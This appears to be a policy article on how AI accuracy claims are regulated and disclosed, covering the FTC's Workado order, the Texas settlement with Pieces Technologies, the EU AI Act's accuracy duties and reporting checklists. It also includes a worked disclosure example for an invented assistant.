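If these allegations are right, the advertisement is a case of spectrum bias. Workado took a figure measured on research summaries, which tend to be formal and similar to one another, and applied it to advertising copy and blog posts. It also applied the figure to other AI systems, although the students had trained the model only on ChatGPT's writing and Workado never checked how well it recognised text from Claude or Bard.

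The model may have done badly on ordinary text because its training data was narrow, but broader training alone would not have supported the claim. Even a detector trained on every kind of writing would need to be tested on marketing copy before anyone could state its accuracy there.

In its own publicity, the FTC confused two of the measures. In April 2025 it announced that independent testing had found an "accuracy rate" of 53 percent on general-purpose content, and an official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". In the complaint, 53.2 percent is the model's sensitivity, the share of AI-written text that it caught. A coin toss would also catch half of the AI-written text, but it would wrongly flag half of the human-written text. If the 53.2 and 74.5 percent came from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the specificity would be 2 × 74.5 − 53.2 = 95.8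 percent, and the model would wrongly flag only about 4 human-written texts in 100. The complaint does not give the proportions, so the true figure could be different. The students who did the testing had no connection with Workado, but they were testing their own model, so the testing was independent only of the company.

The complaint itself is more careful, comparing the detector to a coin toss only for customers who want to know whether their AI-written copy would be detected. Sensitivity is the right measure for them. A student accused of cheating would need to know the false alarm rate, which appears in neither the advertisement nor the complaint.

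No court has ruled on any of these allegations. The FTC issues a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, and Workado settled without admitting or denying the charges. The "Findings" in the FTC's *Decision and Order* cover only who the company is and the FTC's authority to act. The FTC published its complaint and a proposed order for public comment in April 2025, and made the order final on August 21, 2025, after a 3–0 vote.

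### What Workado has to do

The order imposes no fine. For 20 years, Workado may make claims about how well its AI detectors work only if the claims are not misleading and the company already has competent and reliable evidence for them. Workado also had to email its subscribers about the settlement and must file yearly compliance reports for several years. Each violation could cost it up to $53,088.

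The record-keeping terms are the most detailed part. If Workado makes a claim, it must keep the test data and documents on:

- where the data came from and how many items of each class they contained
- how it kept training texts out of the test
- why the test data suit the product's "expected use cases", including why their distribution is appropriate
- any statistical analysis, including confusion matrices, which for a detector are two-by-two tables like those in medicine

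An expert with these records could calculate sensitivity and specificity, and from them the predictive value at any prevalence. Customers have no right to see the records. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a further duty to post a statement of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. Neither the proposed order (the FTC's *Decision and Order*, 2025) nor the final order includes that duty, although the definitions in both still refer to it.

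Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector to outside testing. The second group also wanted the company to publish the detector's efficacy on its website. The FTC declined both requests, replying that the order already dealt adequately with the alleged conduct and that a company's evidence could include independent tests.

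The order binds only Workado, but the ban on deceptive advertising applies to other companies too. Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024) cites 2023 FTC guidance, which warned that a claim might be deceptive if it held only for certain users or under certain conditions. A developer that advertised a benchmark score as its chatbot's general accuracy would seem to run that risk. The Workado case does not settle whether it would also be deceptive to name the benchmark but leave readers to assume that the score applied to their own questions.

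### The Pieces settlement

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells AI that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were using it in 2024. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001 percent and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same figure.

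Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, investigated the company under the state's consumer protection law. In a September 2024 press release, his office said the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. The release included no alternative error rate and no explanation of how investigators reached that conclusion.

The settlement was an assurance of voluntary compliance, with no penalty and no admission of wrongdoing. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, whenever Pieces advertises a metric in the next five years, it must either disclose what the metric means and how it calculated the result, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Pieces must also give customers documents on the product's purpose, known limitations and potentially harmful uses. According to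 Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, these must include whatever users reasonably need to "monitor for patterns of inaccuracy".

Pieces disputed the state's account the day after the announcement. *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (Legal Newsline, 2024) reports that the company maintains it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. Pieces said that the agreement does not mention the safety of its products and that there was no evidence of any risk to the public. It said the agreement concerned only how it reported hallucination rates under an independently developed system for classifying errors by severity. It added that there was no industry-wide system of this kind for summaries of hospital patients' records.

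The dispute is hard to judge from outside because neither side's public statement included the number of summaries checked or the number of severe errors found. The severe error rate also depends on which errors count as severe, so reclassifying an error as "moderate" lowers the rate without changing any summary.

The denominator also matters. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. If the claimed limit applied to summaries, up to 54 could contain a severe error. If it applied to individual statements and each summary had 20 statements (a number invented for illustration), there could be about 1,080 severe errors. The duty to explain the metric would require Pieces to tell hospitals which denominator it used.

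### The rule of three

A simple calculation shows how much checking a claim like this needs. Suppose that each summary independently has a chance p of containing a severe error. The chance that n checked summaries contain none is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A clean result is weak evidence if a much worse product could easily have produced it too. The usual 95 percent limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

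(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If a checker finds no severe errors in n outputs, the true rate of severe errors is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. This is called the rule of three. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 therefore requires checking about 300,000 outputs and finding no severe errors.

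| Summaries checked, with no severe error | Highest rate compatible with the result | Chance that a product with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would also pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 | 0.005% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Practically zero |

A company that checked 1,000 summaries and found no severe errors could honestly report that, but it could not rule out a rate 300 times the one Pieces advertised. If it checked 100,000 and found none, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would be very unlikely, but it still could not establish a rate of 1 in 100,000.

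If the checkers found one severe error, they would need about 475,000 summaries to support the same claim, or about 630,000 if they found two. At three minutes per summary, checking 300,000 would take one clinician 15,000 hours, which is more than seven years of full-time work.

An AI grader could check the summaries faster, but it would miss some errors. If it caught a share Se of the severe ones, the required number of summaries would rise to 3 / (Se · p), or 375,000 if Se is 80 percent. A person would also have to review its false alarms, about 375 of them even if it wrongly flagged only one good summary in a thousand. Waiting for hospital staff to report mistakes would take less work, but the result would depend on how many severe errors they notice, which nobody knows.

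The calculation requires the summaries to be a random sample of those the claim covers. A sample from routine admissions would not support a claim about intensive care, where records are longer and drug doses change more often. Errors may also cluster. For example, if the system always misreads one hospital's abbreviation for a drug, checking 300,000 summaries from hospitals that do not use the abbreviation would not reveal the error. If the company changes the underlying model, the old checks may no longer apply.

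The rule does not show that Pieces' figure was wrong, and the company had produced enough summaries to draw a sample of the necessary size. But the number produced is not evidence of a low error rate unless someone has checked enough of them.

### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties whether or not a company advertises its system's accuracy. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for certain sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in some regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

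*Article 15*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must declare the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use. *Article 13* requires the instructions to state the system's intended purpose and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect its accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also describe performance for specific groups of people and give relevant information about the test data.

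Recital 74, in the Act's explanatory preamble, urges providers to present this information clearly and without misleading statements. The instructions are for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, so an employer would receive them but a job applicant would not.

Article 10 of the Act deals more directly with the fault alleged against Workado. It requires test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and to take account of the setting where people will use the system. A company could not rely on research summaries alone to test a high-risk system intended for marketing copy. However, Workado's detector would probably not count as high-risk when sold to marketers, so these duties would not apply.

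The Act does not set a number for "appropriate" accuracy. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, says that criteria that are both general and useful are inherently difficult to find because the systems and their uses vary so much. It proposes a general principle for setting the level of accuracy, with more detailed guidance for particular areas of risk. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but it does not require providers to use any particular one.

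These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The change took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| What the duties cover | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk purposes in Annex III | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
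| High-risk AI in Annex I products, including medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |

The Omnibus did not change Articles 13 and 15, so providers will have to make the same declarations, but later. Systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A hospital or employer could use an older system for years without receiving a declaration of its accuracy.

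### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act does not normally class a general-purpose chatbot as high-risk, so its developer does not have to declare its accuracy to users. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, therefore treats Article 15 separately from the requirements for the most powerful general-purpose models.

Article 53 of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they tested a model and the results, and to give this documentation to regulators on request. They must also help companies that build products on the model understand its capabilities and limitations. Article 55 requires developers whose models pose a "systemic risk" to evaluate them with standardised methods, including attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. These evaluations are meant to find large-scale dangers, so a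 developer could pass them all without learning how often its chatbot makes everyday errors, such as giving people the wrong tax deadline.

Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet these duties. The code includes a standard form for documenting a model and detailed commitments on systemic risk, but it does not require them to publish accuracy separately for each kind of query. The Omnibus requires the Commission to publish its assessment of whether such codes are adequate.

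A company that turns a general-purpose system into a recruitment tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system and will have to declare the tool's accuracy for recruitment, so it needs to know where the original system fails. Under the amended Article 25, the original developer must tell the company about known limitations and "failure modes" and give it access for testing. The developer has neither duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

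Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists stronger enforcement by the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, among the main changes. The AI Office will supervise most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest search engines. It can demand access to a system, appoint outside auditors and impose fines. These powers enforce the Act's existing duties, so they add no duty to disclose how often a search engine's AI summaries are wrong. General EU law against misleading advertising still applies to false claims a company makes about those summaries.

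### Gaps in the rules

The US Food and Drug Administration's 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests explicitly warns of spectrum bias and recommends studying the people for whom the test is intended. The guidance is not binding, and it concerns medical tests rather than general-purpose AI. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, but this is also only advice because NIST does not regulate AI developers.

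The binding terms differ in what they make companies record, and in who can see it.

| Information | Workado order | Pieces agreement | EU rules for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the metric | On file | In advertising, unless an auditor supports the claim | In the instructions for use |
| Mix of cases in the test | On file | Not specified | On file, and in the instructions where appropriate |
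| Results by group or kind of case | Not specified | Not specified | For groups of people, where appropriate |
| Chance that a given answer is right | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside testing | Optional | An alternative to explaining the metric | Only for some systems |

None of these rules sets a numerical minimum for accuracy, and none requires a chatbot's developer to publish separate results for medical, legal and programming questions. The EU's phrase "groups of persons" would cover a recruitment tool that works worse for older applicants, but it does not clearly cover a chatbot that answers easy questions well and hard ones badly regardless of who asks.

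The two US settlements also restrict only what a company chooses to claim. A seller can avoid gathering evidence by publishing no figure, even if a carefully explained one would have helped buyers. In an email drafted by the FTC, Workado told its customers that it had stopped making its 98 percent claim. The order does not require Workado to replace that figure with a correct one.

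## What should an accuracy claim disclose?

Regulators have not specified what a complete accuracy claim for a chatbot would contain. Medical researchers have had a list for diagnostic tests since 2003, when two dozen journals published the first version of STARD, the reporting standard for studies of such tests. Much of that list also applies to general-purpose AI, as do the lessons from two decades of trying to get researchers to follow it.

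### Reporting checklists in medicine

The current version, STARD 2015, has 30 items. Bossuyt and colleagues wanted readers to be able to judge how biased a study might be and whether its results apply to their own patients. The two items that matter most for spectrum bias are the severity of disease in patients who had it and the other diagnoses in patients who did not. Another item is the two-by-two table, which lets readers work out predictive values for their own patients.

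Two newer checklists cover AI. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) adapts STARD, with 18 new or modified items, following consultation with more than 240 people. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for language models in healthcare, with 19 main items divided into 50 subitems. Some of these apply only to certain tasks, such as summarising records. The table compares what researchers have to report under each checklist. Its middle column uses the wording of the STARD-AI checklist.

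| Subject | STARD 2015 | STARD-AI adds | TRIPOD-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants and setting | Who was eligible, where and when, and whether the sample was consecutive, random or one of convenience | Source of the dataset, and rules for excluding data as well as people | Sources of the data, their make-up, and the dates of the oldest and newest text |
| Fit with the intended use | The test's clinical role, the severity of disease and the alternative diagnoses | Whether the data match the distribution of the condition among the intended patients | Target population and intended users |
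| Reference standard | What it was, why the researchers chose it, and whether its assessors knew the test result | Who labelled the data, and their experience | Assessors' qualifications, instructions and agreement with one another |
| Results | Two-by-two table and margins of error | Any analysis of errors and of bias between groups | Performance on the chosen measures and, for free text, the types of error |
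| Repeating the test | The test in enough detail to replicate it | Software version | Model version, prompts and settings such as temperature |

TRIPOD-LLM has no item for the two-by-two table. That makes sense for free-form writing, but the checklist also covers yes-or-no classification, where researchers would have all four counts.

### Did the checklists improve reporting?

Reporting has improved slowly. The EQUATOR Network (2015), which promotes reporting standards in health research, describes a review of 112 diagnostic studies from twelve leading journals in 2012. On average, they reported 15.3 of the 25 items in the original STARD checklist, up from 11.9 in 2000 and 13.6 in 2004. Half of that gain came by 2004, when STARD was still new, so some of it might have happened without STARD. *Reporting quality of diagnostic accuracy studies* pooled six comparisons of articles from before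 and after STARD and found a gain of 1.4 items.

Some journals only recommend the STARD checklist, but *Radiology* made such checklists compulsory in 2016. Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2023) compared 39 *Radiology* studies from 2015 with 27 from 2019. The median number of checklist items reported rose from 18.0 to 19.5 out of 29. The share of studies with a diagram of how patients moved through the study rose from 38 to 96 percent, but the share with a two-by-two table rose only from 5 to 11 percent, or from two studies to three.

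*European Radiology* endorsed STARD without making it compulsory, which helps separate the effect of *Radiology*'s rule from the general trend. According to *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting*, the share of *European Radiology* studies with a flow diagram rose from 21 to 50 percent over the same years. *Radiology*'s rule therefore probably sped up the spread of diagrams, which an editor can check at a glance. It had no visible effect on two-by-two tables, since the share of studies with them also roughly doubled at *European Radiology*, from 10 to 19 percent. An AI disclosure rule should require the counts themselves, because most researchers omit them when they are free to do so.

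Reporting is weaker to begin with in studies of language models. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 246 radiology papers published up to December 2024. Only 28 percent gave the exact model version, and only 23 percent reported how many times the researchers asked each question. Reporting did not improve after the TRIPOD-LLM checklist appeared in July 2024, and the share of papers with full prompts fell from 52 to 30 percent. Five months is too short to judge the checklist, though, because many of the later papers must have been finished or under review before it came out. But a later review, *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, found that only one of eight studies mentioned such a guideline.

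The missing information would often have changed how readers understood the results. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* found that 21 of 31 studies used invented or selected cases, which may overstate a model's accuracy, and that most studies asked each question once. *Large language models in healthcare quality management* cites Bedi and others' review of 519 healthcare studies, of which 5 percent used real patient data and 1.2 percent assessed calibration.

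A fully reported study can still be badly designed. EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* warns against using the checklist to appraise a study's design. Researchers who compared advanced cancer patients with healthy secretaries could complete all 30 items and still have an accuracy figure that no clinic could use, although the full report would let readers see why.

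### Model cards and system cards

The nearest equivalent in AI is the model card, a short document that Mitchell and others proposed in 2019 to accompany a machine learning model. It covers the model's intended use and its performance, preferably with separate results for different groups of people. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original guidance predates today's general-purpose models and doesn't require developers to link each claimed ability to a benchmark, a prompt and a measure. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness testing, adds that model cards rarely report how much results vary from run to run, and proposes a card that would also cover refusals.

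Dhar and colleagues tried to fill in their own form using developers' published reports. For Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, they entered "N.A." as the measure used for 6 of 11 benchmark scores and found no safety evaluation. Readers can often guess that such a score reports accuracy, but they can't guess how the developer handled unreadable answers or several attempts at one question.

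Developers of leading commercial models now publish longer documents called system cards, which also describe the safeguards and tools around a model and devote much of their space to safety tests. They can contain better evidence than a benchmark table, such as OpenAI's error rates for GPT-5 on prompts that represent ChatGPT conversations. But one system card may mix results for the bare model with results for the finished product, which can search the web or refuse a request and is the only version users interact with.

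*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), the largest audit of public reporting, assembled about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5 percent of combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a result, the outside evaluators had supplied 16.6 percent of these settings and the developers none. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. When several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent threshold about half the time.

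These percentages come from records that volunteers and programs collected from many places, so an empty field may mean only that nobody copied the setting from a system card. The audit also gives every model equal weight, including thousands that few people use. It is therefore stronger evidence that readers struggle to find the information than that the largest developers never publish it.

Reuel and colleagues would trace each score to its exact source. For example, GPT-5's score of 99.4 percent on "MATH" comes from Artificial Analysis's tests on a version called MATH-500. With this information, a reader knows which test produced the number, but not whether the test resembles anything they will ask.

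### Three parts of a disclosure

Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only when it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. The developer of a general-purpose assistant could supply these by describing the queries, the errors and the conditional reliability.

| Part | What the developer states | Misreading that it prevents |
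|---|---|---|
| Queries | Their source and dates | Taking exam questions for users' questions |
| Queries | The rule for selecting and excluding them | Taking a score on unusually hard or clear-cut queries for a typical one |
| Queries | Shares by kind and difficulty | Expecting the average to hold for a different mix |
| Queries | The intended use that they stand for | Applying the score to a use that nobody tested |
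| Errors | Wrong answers and abstentions, counted separately | Treating a system that guesses as equal to one that admits ignorance |
| Errors | Severe errors, with a definition and the number of outputs checked | Counting a wrong dose like a misspelt name, or taking a clean small sample as proof of safety |
| Errors | The grader's sensitivity and specificity | Mistaking the grader's errors for the system's |
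| Conditional reliability | Accuracy by kind of query | Trusting a tax answer because the trivia answers were good |
| Conditional reliability | Accuracy by stated confidence, within each kind | Assuming that "confident" means the same for every question |
| Conditional reliability | Success on repeated attempts | Assuming that what worked once will work again |

An accuracy claim should disclose how the test cases were selected, because selection can change a score more than the choice of model does. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) recommends consecutive cases, because these include the ambiguous patients whom a researcher picking good examples would pass over. The equivalent for a chatbot is a random sample of everything users asked in a given month, with a count of what the developer removed and why. *Recommendations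 for the development and use of imaging test sets* (Chalkidou, Shokraneh and colleagues, 2022) also says developers should report the share of patients whose images the AI could not analyse. A chatbot's developer would likewise report replies that broke off or never arrived.

Every figure also needs a count or a margin of error. Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues complain in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong* that medical AI papers usually print accuracy to two or three decimal places without one, then rank models as if the numbers were exact. The developer should put the model's version, its settings and the test date at the top, since the figures hold only for that configuration.

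### A worked example

Suppose a company advertises Larch, an assistant for the general public, as "94% accurate". All the numbers for Larch are invented. The company drew 10,000 queries at random from one month of English text conversations in its app, using only those of consenting customers. It left out questions with no checkable answer, which were 30 percent of the sample it first drew. An AI grader marked the answers, and specialists judged how much harm each one marked wrong could do. They called an error severe if acting on it could injure someone or cost more than $1,000.

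| Kind of query | Queries | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Severe errors (among the wrong) | Right on all 4 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday facts and advice | 6,000 | 5,820 (97%) | 60 | 120 | 6 | 93% |
| Questions about a supplied document | 2,500 | 2,350 (94%) | 50 | 100 | 10 | 87% |
| Money, tax and law | 1,000 | 850 (85%) | 40 | 110 | 24 | 72% |
| Health and medicines | 500 | 380 (76%) | 50 | 70 | 20 | 60% |
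| All | 10,000 | **9,400 (94%)** | 200 | 400 | 60 | 88% |

Larch labels each answer "confident" or "unsure". The company counted a query as hard if answering it required combining two or more facts. It measured the grader's error rates on answers that specialists had also graded.

| Measure | All queries | Health and medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Simple queries answered correctly | 96% (8,200 of 8,500) | 82% (328 of 400) |
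| Hard queries answered correctly | 80% (1,200 of 1,500) | 52% (52 of 100) |
| "Confident" answers that are right | 98% (8,624 of 8,800) | 90% (270 of 300) |
| "Unsure" answers that are right | 78% (776 of 1,000) | 73% (110 of 150) |
| Right answers that the grader accepts | 99% | 97% |
| Wrong answers that the grader rejects | 80% | 70% |

Correcting for the grader's errors raises the overall score only from 94.0 to 94.2 percent, but lowers the health score from 76 to 73 percent.

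A hospital that wants Larch to answer nurses' questions about medicines should use the row that begins at 76 percent, not the 94 percent figure. Even that row is based on questions from members of the public, and nurses will mostly ask harder ones because they already know the simple answers. Larch's accuracy was 82 percent on simple questions and 52 percent on hard ones, so if 70 percent of nurses' questions are hard, it would be about 0.3 × 82 + 0.7 × 52 = 61 percent. This assumes that nurses' hard questions are no harder than the public's. Using only the "confident" answers would not be good enough either, because one in ten of them would be wrong and a pharmacist would still have to handle 40 percent of the questions. The hospital might reasonably try Larch on questions about its own policy documents instead, since accuracy on supplied documents was 94 percent.

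By contrast, the advertised figure is too low for someone who uses Larch for recipes and quiz answers. On everyday facts, Larch was right 97 percent of the time and made a severe error about once in 1,000 queries, so this user can act on most answers without checking. But if she asks how much of a painkiller is safe, she should read the leaflet in the packet, because the bottom row of the table covers such questions, and there one answer in 25 contained a severe error.

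A regulator would ask whether the advertisement is supported and how much harm the errors could do. For customers like those in the sample, the 94 percent figure is well supported, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point from the sampling of queries. The figure excludes the 30 percent of requests that nobody could grade, and the advertisement should say so. The same slogan would be misleading in a brochure for hospitals. If the sampled mix is typical and Larch answers 10 million such queries a day, a severe error rate of 0.6 percent means 60,000 severe errors a day, a third of them about health. The true number is probably higher, because specialists reviewed only answers that the grader had rejected, and the grader accepts 30 percent of wrong answers about health.

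### Objections to disclosure

A disclosure needs only the share of each kind of query and the results, much as a STARD report describes patients without publishing their records. Developers can keep the queries themselves private, since people tell chatbots about illnesses and debts, and removing their names may not hide who they are. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published summaries of what people ask. Consent is a harder problem because the customers who agree to share their queries may not be typical, as with WildChat's volunteers. If its privacy policy allows, a developer can automatically count the kinds of query across all conversations and report how the sample differs from the whole.

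Test questions also lose their value once they are public, because they end up in training data and later models can memorise them. This is a good reason not to release every question with its result. A developer can still describe the questions, print a few examples and let an outside auditor see the rest. Even a secret test set loses value, as Chalkidou and colleagues warn, if the developer tries many versions of a system on it and reports the best. If 20 versions each had a true accuracy of 90 percent and their scores on 1,000 questions varied independently, the best score would average about 91.8 percent. The inflation would usually be smaller in practice, because versions of one model tend to miss the same questions, but readers still need to know how many versions the developer tried.

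Small groups give noisy estimates. Larch's 76 percent on 500 health queries has a margin of error of 3.7 points either way, and its 52 percent on 100 hard ones has a margin of about 10 points. Leaving these figures out would not help the hospital, which would then assume 94 percent. The better remedy is to collect more of the rare queries. Chalkidou and colleagues suggest including every patient with a rare disease and a random selection of the others. Larch's developer could likewise grade 1,500 extra health queries, which would halve the 3.7-point margin, and then weight health queries at their true 5 percent share when calculating the average.

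The most serious objection is that developers can choose flattering categories. Larch's developer could merge health with everyday facts under the name "personal questions" and report 95.4 percent, which is higher than the headline figure. No disclosure form can rule this out, but choosing flattering categories becomes harder if companies in the same market have to use the same list of question kinds and fix it before testing. STARD asks researchers to separate the comparisons they planned in advance from those they thought of later. An auditor with the question-level results could also regroup them. A shared list would have a drawback, since developers would work hardest on the kinds it names.

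Readers ignore long tables, and short ones may not help much either. Kovach and colleagues found that showing people how often an AI assistant's verdicts were correct barely changed how they used its advice. Few of Larch's users would open its disclosure, so the table is mainly for people who choose or check systems for others, such as a hospital's purchasing staff, journalists and regulators. Reuel and colleagues present the same records in two forms, one for researchers and one for policy readers. Users need something shorter, such as a note beside a health answer saying that the system did not correctly answer about one in four such questions.

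Finally, companies change their models within weeks, so even a careful disclosure may describe a system that no longer exists. Pan and colleagues accept this and conclude that developers must retest the affected parts whenever they change a prompt, a tool or the model. Much of that work can run automatically with a fixed test set and an AI grader, and developers already run similar tests before a release. The main expense is specialists' time, so a developer could repeat the automatic tests at every change and the specialists' review less often, giving the date of each. Hospitals and other large customers can also ask for a locked version, which McKinney and colleagues recommend for evaluations.

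### Composite reliability scores

The ten items could be combined into one reliability score, similar to the one the Princeton researchers made for AI agents. Such a score covers more than accuracy, but like any average, it can hide poor results behind good ones.

Suppose two invented assistants are equally accurate and are rated from 0 to 100 on two other qualities, with equal weight for each.

| Assistant | Gives the same result each time | Recognises its own errors | Composite score |
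|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| Rowan | 55 | 85 | 70 |

A company that has tested an assistant on a fixed set of routine tasks and lets it run unattended would prefer Alder, while a law firm whose staff can check the answers the assistant marks as doubtful would prefer Rowan. If the publisher counted consistency twice, Alder would lead 77 to 65, although neither assistant had changed.

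McKinney and colleagues similarly argue that an aggregate score on MedHELM, which tests models on 121 clinical tasks, can hide variation between tasks. A composite score is still useful for tracking one system over time or narrowing a list of forty products to five. Anyone who publishes one should list the component scores and their weights beside it. The final choice depends on the component scores, because only the buyer knows which kind of failure would do the most harm.

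### Who needs the information and who can measure it

Users and regulators need different information from a disclosure. A user deciding whether to act on an answer needs only the accuracy for that kind of query at that level of confidence. A regulator has to judge whether the claim is honest and how much total harm the errors cause, which requires the selection rule, the definition of a severe error, the question-level results and the number of queries. As Pan and colleagues note, incident reports can't be turned into rates without knowing how much use produced them. Fifty complaints about an assistant, for example, could come from 1,000 conversations or from a billion.

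Some of this information is out of the developer's reach.

| Information | Who can measure it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, abstentions and success on repeated attempts for a published test | The developer, with an outside auditor as a check |
| Mix of queries across all customers | The developer |
| Mix of queries in one workplace | The organisation that deploys the system |
| How common the condition is among the cases put to the system | The deploying organisation |
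| How often staff notice an error, and what a missed one costs | The deploying organisation |
| Total number of severe errors in use | Neither alone: the developer has the volume and the deployers see the consequences |

For yes-or-no tasks, developers can make the deploying organisation's work easier. Chalkidou and colleagues want sellers of screening AI to report predictive values at the prevalence found in British screening programmes. A general-purpose developer has no single prevalence, but it could follow Cabitza and colleagues' suggestion to report results across a range of plausible ones. The user of a contract checker could then look up the results for 2 percent faulty clauses or for 20 percent. These results would still depend on sensitivity and specificity staying the same, so they are a starting point for a local test.

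McKinney and colleagues describe a form of local test called silent deployment, in which the system answers live cases but staff do not see or use its answers. The hospital considering Larch could run it on 400 of its nurses' questions and have pharmacists grade the results, without putting patients at risk. If 61 percent were right, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to reject the plan. A silent test cannot measure how often nurses would catch a wrong answer, because they never see the answers. The hospital would need a supervised trial to measure that. It would also have to repeat at least part of the work when the developer replaced the model, which it can do only if the developer discloses the change.
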